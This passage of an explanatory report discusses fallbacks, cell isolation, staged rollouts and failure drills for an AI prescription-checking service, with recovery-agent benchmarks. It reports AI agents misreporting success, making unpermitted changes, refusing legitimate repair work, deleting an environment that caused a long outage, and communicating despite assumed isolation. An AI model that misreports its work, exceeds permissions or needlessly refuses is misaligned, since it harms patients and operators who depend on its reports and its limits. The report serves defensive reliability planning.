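| Instructions stored elsewhere | A file in the service's own storage | The same deletion or bad update that broke the service | A read-only copy with a second provider |

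If the cloud provider locks the account, the agent loses everything in the last four rows at once, along with the machine it runs on. Its reliability on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that it will work during an outage.

Missing readings can be more dangerous than alarming ones, because an agent may take an empty error log as a sign of health. Meta (2023) built a separate system that feeds artificial data into its monitoring tools and checks that the right alert reaches an engineer in time. The pharmacy's test prescription serves a similar purpose. If no answer arrives, either the service or the test program has failed, and someone should investigate.

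### Three outages that blocked their own repair

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command meant to measure spare network capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. A program that should have stopped the command had a bug. According to Facebook (2021), the disconnection then made its DNS servers unreachable. These servers translate names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. They still worked, but they withdraw from the internet when they cannot reach a data centre.

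Facebook's internal network carried both its service and the means of repairing it. When that network failed, engineers could not reach the data centres remotely, and many of their repair tools needed DNS, which was unavailable. The separate emergency network was down too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the outage at about six hours.

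The engineers still lacked reliable readings when the network came back. Tens of thousands of people and thousands of systems queried the monitoring tools at once, and some tools received four to ten times their usual daily peak. According to Meta, monitoring worked poorly for several more hours. The company has since prioritized queries from people and essential systems.

OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024 began when a new program for collecting measurements overloaded the control planes of the company's server clusters with requests, and the control planes failed in most of the large clusters. The servers could run for a while without a control plane, but the DNS service they used to find one another depended on it. Cached addresses hid the problem for about 20 minutes while the program spread to more clusters.

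OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that engineers identified the cause at 15:16 Pacific time, the minute customers began to notice the outage. They only had to remove the program causing it, but that required the overloaded control plane. They tried three ways to regain access at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the control plane's administrative interface, and adding capacity to the control plane. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last recovered at 19:38, more than four hours after it. A recovery agent that found the cause instantly would have saved almost no time unless it also had another way to access the clusters.

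Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost a central database service in Virginia late on 19 October 2025. Three copies of a program, each in a different zone, kept the service's DNS records up to date. A slow copy overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left the record empty, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the automation could not repair it. Running the copies in separate zones did not prevent this, because they all updated the same record.

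Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes. Their repair tools also depended on the database, so they first applied temporary fixes that let some internal services reach it, then corrected the record by hand. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS management console for the first hour and a half. The fault was in Virginia, but some customers had trouble signing in to other regions too.

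The support system had a fallback and switched to another region as planned. A program that supplies account details then began returning invalid data, and the support system refused legitimate customers. The support system's designers had arranged for it to bypass that program if the program did not respond, but not if it returned invalid data. Customers could not open or update support cases for nearly three hours.

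The database recovered by 02:40, but other services had trouble until 14:20. The system that manages servers had built up more work than it could finish, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later, automatic health checks kept removing healthy equipment from service, so engineers switched off the automatic failover. An agent that relied on written instructions would have had none for the backlog, and one that acted on the health checks might have made the removals worse.

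### When the agent repeats the mistake that caused the fault

A recovery agent can have every tool it needs and still misjudge the fault. Suppose an AI coding agent changes the pharmacy's software so that it converts children's weights from pounds to kilograms twice. The doses come out too low, and the pharmacy receives complaints. A recovery agent from the same model family reads the change, finds it as reasonable as the first agent did, and restarts a server instead of undoing the change.

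Copies of one model often make the same errors, as the card-game experiment showed, so the hospital should not assume that a fresh copy will catch what the first one missed. The same risk applies to destructive actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS that an agent guessed would affect only the test system. A recovery agent built on the same model could make the same guess.

The safest first step is therefore one that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. If the service began to fail after an update, a script can return it to the last version that passed its tests, whatever the fault in the update. For problems that a rollback doesn't solve, the hospital should use a model from another developer and give it the raw logs without the first agent's explanation. The second model is then less likely to repeat the first agent's mistake, though it still could.

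### How well agents repair systems

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 repair tasks. Each task broke a running business application and gave the agent an hour and limited permissions to fix it. To pass, the agent had to get the application working under continuing traffic, make a fix that lasted, and leave everything else alone. The best setup, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

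Half of the agents took the first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents declared success while the application was still failing, and others later made changes that undid their own repair.

Agents that left the system alone after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that changed something else. Harder cases might explain part of this gap, but on eleven of twelve individual tasks, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that took five minutes or more.

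The agents made unpermitted changes in 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts. For the eight models with five reasoning-effort settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks occasionally made them refuse legitimate repair work, although a retry usually solved this. Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

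Results were much worse when faults overlapped. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults into a live system over an hour, so that around six were active at a time. They scored ten methods on grouping the alarms, locating each cause and repairing it. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it for grouping and locating. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

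The winner combined a rule-based program for grouping alarms with one language model call per run. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5 points and had the highest repair rate. Some agents left users worse off than doing nothing would have.

This test was deliberately harsh. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models rather than the strongest available. One of the agents that resolved no faults in the long test resolved 17% from start to finish when a run had only five faults, though other conditions also differed. A hospital with one fault a month faces conditions closer to those in Incident-Arena. But it most needs its fallback during a large outage, which produces many alarms with overlapping causes.

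In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) reports a similar weakness from his experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. He finds Claude superhuman at searching logs, but it still confuses correlation with cause, so it does not replace human judgement.

AI tools have reportedly caused outages too. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS engineers let the company's coding tool Kiro make changes in December 2025, and that it chose to delete and rebuild an environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to manage their costs. A senior employee described at least two outages and said that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon rejects this account, but it added peer review afterwards. AI can also contribute less directly. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for AI-discovered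 security flaws caused system failures.

### Keeping the speed and limiting the damage

The argument for using a recovery agent is that it is fast. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes Boris Tane's proposal that agents answer every alarm and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Tane has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein replies that the proposal puts one extremely complex system in control of another, and he considers AI agents the most complex software ever built.

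As a rough calculation, suppose a person on call needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in and fix a fault, while a successful agent needs five. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, it saves an average of 15 minutes per incident. If it also makes one incident in ten worse, that saving disappears once each of those mistakes adds 150 minutes. A single mistake that adds 13 hours would cancel the savings from about 50 incidents. Limiting the damage an agent can do therefore matters more than raising its success rate by a few percentage points.

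The following limits would preserve most of the speed:

- The agent may restart the service, return it to a stored version and switch to the second model. It may not delete data, change permissions, or edit the dose table or the monitor.
- Its credentials enforce this list, because agents in Incident-Arena often exceeded their permissions.
- It makes one change, then only watches real traffic for ten minutes. After two failed attempts, it stops.
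- It may take only one server out of service at a time. AWS is adding a similar cap on how much equipment its health checks can remove.
- The alarm calls a person at the same moment as it starts the agent. If the agent fails, the hospital has then lost no time waiting for it to give up.

The last limit differs from Tane's proposal and means people will lose some sleep. The hospital could relax it for faults that the agent has repaired many times, such as a full log disk.

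### How many prescriptions people can check

Pharmacists are the final fallback, and their capacity is limited. If each pharmacist checks 30 prescriptions an hour, checking 4,000 a day takes 133 hours of work, or 17 pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. If the hospital spreads those shifts evenly over the day, about six pharmacists are on duty at a time and can together check 180 prescriptions an hour.

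That is enough for the daily total but not for the morning, when 500 prescriptions arrive an hour from eight to noon. By noon, 1,280 would be waiting. The other 2,000 arrive over the next 20 hours, so the queue would not clear until about four the next morning. A prescription that joined it at noon would wait seven hours if staff worked in order of arrival. The hospital has to move shifts to the morning and decide in advance which prescriptions go first.

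The pharmacy probably doesn't employ the 17 pharmacists needed to check every prescription, since the model normally does this work. Four pharmacists working eight-hour shifts could check 960 prescriptions a day, or 24% of the total. The fixed dose limit could help staff find the riskiest ones, and the rest would have to wait or go to another pharmacy. Overtime may cover a one-day outage, but an 18-day suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 would require 2,400 hours of checking.

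### Skill that fades

The rate of 30 an hour assumes that pharmacists still check prescriptions as well as they did before the model was introduced. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

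The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study design cannot establish that AI caused the drop in detection. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. It also did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors were also busier, because the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the tool was off, which regular practice might correct more quickly than a lost skill.

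It is unclear how far this applies to pharmacists. If their detection rate fell by the same proportion, a pharmacist who used to catch 90% of errors would catch 71%. Out of 40 errors a day, pharmacists would miss about twelve instead of four. New staff who have never worked without the model could be slower as well. At 20 prescriptions an hour, a day's work would take 25 pharmacists instead of 17.

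Practice takes little time. If 17 pharmacists each spent an hour a week checking prescriptions without seeing the model's answers, they would get through 510 of the week's 28,000. Their answers would also help the hospital measure how often its models fail together.

### Reviewers who lean on the model

A pharmacist who sees the model's answer first is no longer an independent check. Suppose the primary makes 40 errors a day and pharmacists working alone miss 10% of them, or four. If the screen shows "clear" in those 40 cases and the pharmacists accept half of them without a full check, they miss all 20 errors in that half and two of the 20 in the other half. That makes 22 missed errors a day, although the pharmacists' knowledge has not changed.

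A pharmacist who is unsure about a dose may ask the hospital's chat assistant. If the assistant uses a model from the same family as the primary model, both may have learned the same outdated maximum dose. The hospital's records would then show that a model and a person approved the prescription, even though both relied on the same source. If the assistant and the primary model share a provider, an outage at that provider will make both unavailable.

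The pharmacist should therefore review the prescription and the patient's record and enter a decision before seeing the model's answer. Doing this for every prescription would take too long, so the hospital can reserve it for dangerous drugs and a random sample of the rest. To check doubtful doses, staff need an official drug reference that they can open without the assistant.

Tane wants the recovery agent to call the on-call engineer during an outage with the evidence already assembled. This saves time, but it leads the engineer to start from the agent's theory. If the agent has confused correlation with cause, the logs it selects will probably support the mistake. The engineer should therefore look at a few raw readings before opening the agent's summary.

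### The minimum for emergency access

Staff who can diagnose the fault still need a way in. All three outages disrupted DNS, and in all three the engineers lost tools or access that they needed for the repair. OpenAI responded by promising emergency access to the control plane that would work in any circumstances. A hospital needs at least three things:

1. **A separate login.** The emergency account must not rely on the hospital's usual login service, or on a phone app that needs that service to confirm a sign-in. An account in another region of the same cloud may not be separate enough, as some AWS customers discovered.
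2. **A separate network path.** A laptop with a mobile connection from a different telecoms company avoids the hospital's internet link. Staff should confirm that the path does not lead back through the hospital's own network or DNS, since Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one.
3. **Printed or offline instructions.** These should include numeric addresses as well as names, the commands for switching to the second model and restoring the last good version, the location of every backup, and the phone numbers of staff and suppliers. A file on the hospital's shared drive doesn't count.

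People using emergency access also need monitoring data. Meta considered moving some of its monitoring to outside servers after 2021 but decided against it, because it could not tell in advance which data it would need and its engineers would have had to use unfamiliar tools in a crisis. A hospital has a simpler problem, because an outside program that sends one test prescription a minute is enough to show whether the service works, and anyone can read the result.

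An emergency account is itself a risk because it is powerful. The hospital should keep its password and security key in a sealed envelope in a safe, where no agent can read them, and require two people to open it. Any use of the account should raise an alarm, and staff should change the password afterwards. The person on duty at night must be able to open the safe. Facebook judged that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. A hospital may decide differently about a locked server room if patients are waiting for medicine.

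## Containing a failure instead of switching to a fallback

Some engineers distrust fallbacks such as an emergency login or a standby model because they may go unused for a year. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at AWS, explains in an article why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, which he defines as different mechanisms that run only after the normal one has failed. He prefers to make the normal path more reliable or to run the alternative all the time.

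### The case against fallbacks

Gabrielson starts with a program that asks its computer for memory and doesn't get any. A programmer could add a second way of getting memory, for instance from slower disk storage. He has several objections:

- It is hard to test. A test can make the first request fail, but it can't easily recreate a computer that is short of memory everywhere.
- The second method can fail too.
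- It can make the trouble worse, because other programs may need the same disk.
- It may go unused for years, so a bug can stay hidden until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works.

All four problems appeared in an outage at Amazon around 2001. The website had begun to show delivery speeds for every product, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The supply chain database could not answer so many queries, so Amazon gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If its cache failed, a server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the database locked up when every server queried it. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery speeds.

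The pharmacy could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a cache answers 95% of the pharmacy's patient record lookups. If the cache fails and the software sends every lookup to the record system, the pharmacy will put twenty times its usual load on that system, and the wards may lose access to their records too.

Instead of a fallback, Gabrielson suggests improving the normal path, returning an error and letting the caller try again, or sending data before anyone needs it. For example, AWS gives its servers login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a fault in the delivery system does no immediate harm. He mainly proposes turning the fallback into failover by running both mechanisms all the time and choosing between their answers at random.

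For the pharmacy, that would mean giving each model half of the prescriptions, instead of sending the second model only 5%. If the second model is wrong 2% of the time and the primary 1%, errors rise from 40 a day to 60. The load on the surviving model also still doubles when the other one fails. Having both models check every prescription avoids both problems, because the software uses the primary's answer whenever there is one, and losing the primary adds no work to the second model. But the hospital then pays for 4,000 extra checks a day.

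### Where the argument does not reach

Gabrielson accepts that some functions can't stop. Passengers still have to find their gates when an airport's display boards fail, so staff write flight details on whiteboards, which are hard to read and often out of date. Patients likewise still need medicine when a system fails. For such cases, he advises using the fallback as often as possible in normal operation.

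Some of his alternatives are also unavailable to customers of an AI provider. Amazon can make its own database more reliable, but a hospital can't do the same for its provider's model, and reliability doesn't help if the provider withdraws the model.

His evidence is one company's experience. He does not count the outages that fallbacks prevented, and people rarely write a post-mortem when a fallback works. The fallback of 2001 did so much damage because it moved its load to a database that the warehouses also needed. A rule-based dose checker on its own machine does not share a resource in this way. His argument is therefore strongest against a fallback that is normally idle and that shares a resource with something important.

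Even a good fallback has limited capacity, though, so it helps if each failure is small.

### Separate pools

A bulkhead is a wall that keeps a leak in one part of a ship from flooding the rest. In software, it is a separate pool of servers, connections or usage allowance for each kind of work, so an overload in one pool doesn't spread to the others. *Workload Isolation with Queue Sharding* (Perham, 2019) recommends three queues, for critical, ordinary and bulk jobs. If one user submits 100,000 bulk jobs, they delay other bulk jobs but not critical ones.

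Suppose the pharmacy's model accepts 600 requests an hour, and a researcher submits 10,000 old prescriptions for a study. In a single queue, new prescriptions would wait almost 17 hours. If the hospital reserves 500 requests an hour for new prescriptions, the study takes 100 hours and no patient waits for it. The separation has to hold at every layer. Two queues in the hospital's software achieve little if the provider applies one limit to the whole account and the study's program can bypass the queue.

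### Cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service that handles a fixed share of the users. Suppose the pharmacy runs ten cells, each serving a tenth of the wards with its own servers, database, dose table and credentials. A corrupted database, or a wrong command given with one cell's credentials, then affects 400 prescriptions a day instead of 4,000. At the morning peak, two pharmacists can check the failed cell's 50 prescriptions an hour by hand. Without cells, a failure at that hour would require 17 pharmacists.

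Cells leave average downtime unchanged, but all ten almost never fail together by coincidence. If each cell is independently down 1% of the time, the average ward is also down 1% of the time, and at least one cell is down almost 10% of the time. Nearly every total failure then has a cause that affects all the cells, such as a faulty configuration or model update sent to all ten at once, or an outage at a provider they all use. Cells don't protect against these failures. Running five cells on each of two developers' models would limit a provider outage to half the cells.

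Cells also make capacity easier to test. In *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, MacCárthaigh describes the system Amazon uses to check whether its customers' servers are working. Engineers have tested how many checks one cell can sustain, and they add another cell when the load approaches that limit.

### Overlapping pairs

Some requests crash any server that handles them. If one ward's system sends a malformed record and keeps retrying, it can bring down a whole pool, one server after another. Dividing eight servers into four fixed pairs limits the loss to a quarter of the wards. Shuffle sharding does better by letting the pairs overlap. Eight servers form

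8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs

so the share of users who lose both servers falls to 1 in 28, as AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) explains. Suppose the hospital has 28 wards of equal size, each with a different pair, and one ward's requests crash both of its servers:

- That ward loses its service.
- Twelve wards lose one of their two servers and continue on the other.
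- Fifteen wards lose nothing.

Each surviving server then carries 29% more work, so it needs that much spare capacity. The twelve wards also depend on software that detects a failed server and tries the other one. An AWS blog post includes this condition, but it puts the impact at 1 in 56 because it counts each pair twice. The odds improve quickly in larger systems. According to Grafana's *Shuffle sharding*, if each customer gets four of 50 servers, two customers have a 71% chance of sharing none and a 0.0004% chance of sharing all four. Brooker (2026) also changes the assignments from time to time, so that nobody shares servers with a troublesome neighbour for long.

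### Running on the last good state

A statically stable system keeps working on its last good state when it loses its control plane. Cloudflare's network did this twice in 2026. On 12 June, its dashboard and management API failed, but the network went on delivering stored files, according to Exame's *A internet caiu* (2026). The same thing happened on 26 November, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). Customers sometimes could not make changes in the meantime. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* mentions one who had trouble setting up a web address for a new product.

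MacCárthaigh describes a method for building such systems that he calls constant work. Every few seconds, Amazon's health checkers send a complete table of results to its DNS servers. The table is always the same size, so a power cut that makes tens of thousands of checks fail creates no extra work. If one copy is corrupted or missing, the next replaces it. The method suits small amounts of data. MacCárthaigh considers it wasteful for a website that needs 100 servers at its peak and half as many at other times.

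In the pharmacy, each cell could regularly fetch a complete copy of its prompt, dose table and login token, and use the last copy if the control plane fails. The cell could then run until the first of these items expires. If a token lasts 12 hours and the cell renews it every hour, the cell can run for at least 11 hours after a failure. A longer-lived token would extend this, but it would also give an agent more time to misuse it, so the hospital should give long-lived tokens only the rights needed to read records and check prescriptions. Patient data go out of date sooner, so the screen should show how old the copy is.

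### Staged rollout with automatic return

A staged rollout limits the damage from bad updates. The new version goes to one cell first. Software compares that cell with the others and restores the old version if the results get worse. An update that crashes the checking software shows up within minutes, and one cell receives about three prescriptions in ten minutes on average.

A small fall in quality takes much longer to notice. Suppose an update doubles the model's error rate from 1% to 2%, which raises one cell's errors from four a day to eight. Even if pharmacists found every error, they could not tell much from a single day:

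| Alarm rule for one cell | False alarm with the old model | Catches the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in a day | 2% | 41% |
| 40 or more errors in a week | 2% | 99% |

The first stage of a model or prompt change should therefore last a week. In that week, the worse model would cause 28 extra errors in one cell, compared with 280 if all ten cells received it.

One cell has to receive the new version first. The hospital could choose a cell that serves low-risk patients, but a fault in children's doses may not show up there. Before the first stage, staff should run the new version on past prescriptions from the wards that will receive it last.

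### Models, prompts and agents

These methods protect an AI system only if they cover the parts that change its behaviour. If a hospital requests a model by a general name, all ten cells may switch to a new version at once whenever the provider releases one. Requesting a fixed version, where the provider offers it, lets the hospital update one cell at a time. But providers eventually retire old versions, and they may change the software around a model without changing the model's name. Running the same 200 test prescriptions every night would help reveal such changes.

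Prompts, dose limits and the monitor's alarm thresholds should go through the same stages as software, even though each is a quick edit and sometimes an urgent one. If a dose limit is dangerously high, staff can shorten the first stage instead of skipping it. If that stage ran for ten minutes in one cell, the other nine cells would handle about 25 prescriptions under the old limit, and pharmacists could check those by hand.

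Agents need separate memories and tools. Some agents save notes for later tasks, and if all ten cells share one memory, an agent's mistaken note that a ward records weights in pounds spreads to every cell without any update. Each agent should read and write only its own cell's notes and hold credentials for that cell alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents assumed to be isolated in an OpenAI test were communicating, so the hospital has to check that its own agents are isolated.

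Limiting how fast an agent can make changes also helps. If it can alter only 20 patient records an hour without a person's approval, a mistake about weights does little damage before someone notices.

### What Cloudflare changed after 2025

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began with an automatic update to a machine-learning model that recognises bots. On 5 December, an urgent security change disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies a weakness common to both incidents. The company released new software in stages, first to employees and then to free customers, but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds.

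Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had finished its reforms:

- A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, watches the results and restores the old configuration if they worsen.
- When a service receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one.
- Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. One of them, which runs customers' own programs, went through more than 50 deployments in a week, with free customers first.
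- Engineers have backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services.

Cloudflare claims that its system would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, because the file was too large for the software to load. If a file loads correctly but contains a wrong number, such as a dose limit ten times too high, keeping the previous file would not help, and only the staged release could catch the error.

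The reforms caused an outage before they were complete. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new cleanup program meant to replace risky manual work. The program queried a database for the address blocks that customers wanted to remove. Because the query left one value empty, the database returned every block, and the program began deleting them. It deleted about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The rest survived because the program deleted blocks one at a time, but nothing stopped it automatically. At that pace, it would have deleted them all in a little over three hours.

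Stopping the program did not restore the deleted addresses. Some customers restored their own, but others had also lost settings, and engineers did not finish repairing those until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the deletions began. Cloudflare was still developing the means to return quickly to an earlier state. It also promised a circuit breaker to halt changes that are too fast or too broad. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped this program in about five minutes.

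Later incidents in 2026 were mostly narrower:

| Date | What failed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May to 3 June, and 5 June | Website certificates in an unsupported format | Some sites, twice in a week |
| 6 June | Hardware in Dallas | One data centre, for 20 minutes |
| 12 June and 26 November | Dashboard and management API | Administration, while delivery continued |
| 22 June | Network links; Cloudflare investigated a fibre cut | X, Reddit and other services |

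The certificate fault is the least encouraging, since Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reports that the same kind of error returned two days after Cloudflare had fixed it. The June disruption was a different kind of failure, because staged configuration does not protect against a cut cable. *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* (Combs, 2026) reports a suspected cable cut in eastern North America, and *Widespread internet outage knocks major sites and services offline* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had dealt with most of the congestion that afternoon.

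None of these incidents repeats the 2025 pattern, in which one configuration change broke the network worldwide within seconds. But seven months is a short record for a rare kind of failure. An August copy of Cloudflare's list of post-mortems shows no outage after May, but the list also omits the February outage, so it is weak evidence that the reforms have held.

### When containment fails: stop, reduce or continue

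If a fault disables every check, the hospital can stop dispensing, continue with a simpler check, or continue with none. Cloudflare now makes this choice separately for each service. When its bot detector failed in November, the network blocked traffic by default, although letting some bots through would have done far less harm. An agent that can delete records, by contrast, should stop if its monitor is unreachable.

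The choice depends on whether a delay or an unchecked error would do more harm. The table shows how many patients are seriously harmed per 10,000 prescriptions of each kind, using invented numbers.

| Prescription | Hold for four hours | Fixed dose limit only | No check | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 1 | 20 | 50 | Stop |
| First antibiotic for sepsis | 200 | 4 | 10 | Reduced check |
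| Antidote for severe poisoning | 3,000 | 60 | 20 | No check |

For an antidote such as atropine, the dose limit does more harm than good. A single rule for the whole pharmacy would be wrong for at least two of the three kinds of drug. Pharmacists and doctors should estimate such figures in advance and build the choice into the software, because otherwise the software will use whatever default a programmer left.

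Stopping a system also does harm, possibly to people far from the fault. When Microsoft's email failed in November 2026, the UK's National Pharmacy Association warned of possible prescription delays, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

Some work can't stop immediately. On 13 November 2026, the US aviation authority halted departures nationwide for about four hours after communication and radar problems. Aircraft already in the air had to land. *The Internet Brief #2* (João, 2026) tracked this in data on in-flight Wi-Fi, where the number of active addresses on US airlines fell to 15% of the previous day's level. An agent may also be partway through a task when the hospital stops it. If it has converted 200 of 500 weights from pounds to kilograms, stopping it leaves mixed units, which are more dangerous than either unit alone. The agent should therefore work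 on a copy that replaces the live records only when every weight has been converted.

If the hospital continues without checks, the software should record every prescription it releases so that pharmacists can review them afterwards, starting with those where harm to a patient could still be avoided. It should also set an end time, perhaps two hours, after which someone has to renew the decision.

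## Testing fallbacks and assessing one system from start to finish

A hospital can plan what its software should do when every check fails, but it finds out whether the plan works only when something breaks. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose, which they call *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that exchange messages, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. Injecting faults into a live service is called *chaos engineering*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, says it began with Netflix's Simian Army, which deliberately caused failures in the company's own systems.

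A drill has to reproduce a whole failure class. Switching off only the primary model isn't enough, because the provider's login, network and billing keep working.

### Four drills for the pharmacy

The targets below are examples, and a hospital should set its own before the drill starts.

| Drill | Pass | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Block every network address of the first provider | For four hours, including the morning peak, 99% of prescriptions get a usable answer within five minutes, and normal service then returns | Old connections stay open, so the primary keeps answering |
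| Disable the shared login service | The people on duty switch models and roll back the service within 30 minutes | Everyone is still logged in from the morning |
| Feed in known hard cases | The checks stop at least 60% of the planted errors and hold no more than 3% of correct prescriptions | Staff have already tuned the monitor on these cases |
| Restore the separate copy using only emergency credentials | Within eight hours, a rebuilt service handles 200 test prescriptions correctly | Someone fetches a missing key from the live account |

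A drill that blocks the AI provider at the firewall should cover the provider's login and file storage as well as its models. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so staff also have to close the ones already open. They should run the drill twice, with the firewall rejecting each request at once in the first run and silently discarding it in the second. When requests are discarded, only a time limit can start the switch to the fallback.

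This drill tests only the hospital's own route to the provider. If the second provider rents machines in the first provider's data centre, the second model will work throughout the drill but fail when that data centre goes down. The hospital can't switch off a data centre to test this, so it needs both providers to state in writing whether they share one.

If login tokens last 12 hours, a two-hour drill that disables the login may pass because staff are already logged in, even though nobody could have logged in afresh. Staff should cancel the existing tokens or start from machines that nobody has used that day. The hospital should choose participants at random from the night rota, because the administrator who set up the emergency account will get in faster than anyone else.

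The drill could lock out the people who are supposed to end it, so a timer on a separate machine should restore the login after an hour, whatever happens.

The hospital can build a set of hard cases by reusing its planted errors and adding prescriptions that both models got wrong in earlier tests. The set also needs many correct prescriptions, because otherwise a monitor that held every prescription would pass the test. Staff will adjust the prompts until the monitor handles the cases they know correctly, so someone else should replace part of the set before each drill.

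These cases test whether the checks catch individual errors. To test whether staff notice a silent fall in quality, the hospital can run a weaker model on copies of one ward's prescriptions and feed its results into the usual quality figures, without telling the people who monitor them. The hospital passes if those people raise the alarm within a week. No patient is at risk, because the ward still acts on the primary's answers.

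The tools that supply information to a model can also fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program placed between an agent and its tools that can return fake errors, delay answers, drop them silently or alter their contents. The hospital could test its allergy lookup with all four faults. An altered reply that lists no allergies is harder to handle than an error message because it looks like a normal reply. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a warning against expecting a larger model to cope better.

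The program's mix of faults is based on incidents that people reported publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because people report some kinds of fault more readily than others, the paper recommends the program for stress tests but not for certification. A hospital's collection of past errors is also skewed toward the kinds that people report more readily.

**Restoring from the copy.** The team starts with a new laptop, the sealed emergency credentials and an empty account at another provider, while the firewall blocks the main account. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann notes that recovering an AI agent can also depend on service accounts, API keys and login systems. The drill will show which of these exist only in the account that the hospital is pretending to have lost. The worst case is finding that the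 backup's decryption key is stored only there, because the team could not read the backup without it.

A service can start and still be unfit for use, even if the backup program reported that it finished successfully. Before reopening the service, staff should compare the number of records with totals stored elsewhere, look up a sample of patients and run the test prescriptions.

A drill that goes badly can harm patients, so the hospital should begin with a copy of the system, then use one cell, and move to the whole pharmacy only when the smaller drills pass. Extra pharmacists should be on duty, and the drill should end at once if any urgent prescription waits more than ten minutes. In PYMNTS's *Chaos Engineering*, Laurent Domb of AWS likewise advises controlled disruptions with little or no effect on customers. The last stage must still include the morning peak, because a switch that works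 at a quiet hour may fail under a full load.

### Published drills with AI services

Companies rarely publish the results of such drills. Two accounts come from Nguyen, an engineer at Buildkite, which makes software that runs automatic tests on other companies' code. The first, *Fault-injecting our LLM provider to trust Bifrost fallbacks*, describes a service that uses a language model to summarise failed tests. Nguyen made OpenAI appear to return two kinds of error, code 429 (too many requests) and code 500 (a fault at the provider). Bifrost, the gateway in front of the model, was supposed to send the work elsewhere, but did so only after Nguyen corrected two mistakes in the set-up. *Buildkite tests LLM fallback resilience with simulated OpenAI outages*, an automated summary by PulseAugur, identifies the problems as limits on retries and the handling of slow responses, and names Claude Haiku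 4.5 as the fallback.

The second drill removed one of the three Amazon data-centre zones that hosted about 800 test machines. A language model was sorting test failures to decide which tests to rerun. Nguyen reports in *Game day on our build cluster* that the sorting stopped working because it depended on a single OpenAI connection. Adding the gateway fixed this and exposed two more bugs.

Both accounts are self-published and credit the same gateway product with the repair. Engineers have little reason to invent their own mistakes, though, so the finding that the fallback did not work at first is more credible than the praise for the product. Neither drill seems to have stopped the gateway itself, which now carries every request. The same gap could arise at a company like ZenBusiness, where one gateway handles all requests to language models, according to its *Mitigating LLM Outages*. A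 drill there should test the loss of the gateway as well as the loss of a provider.

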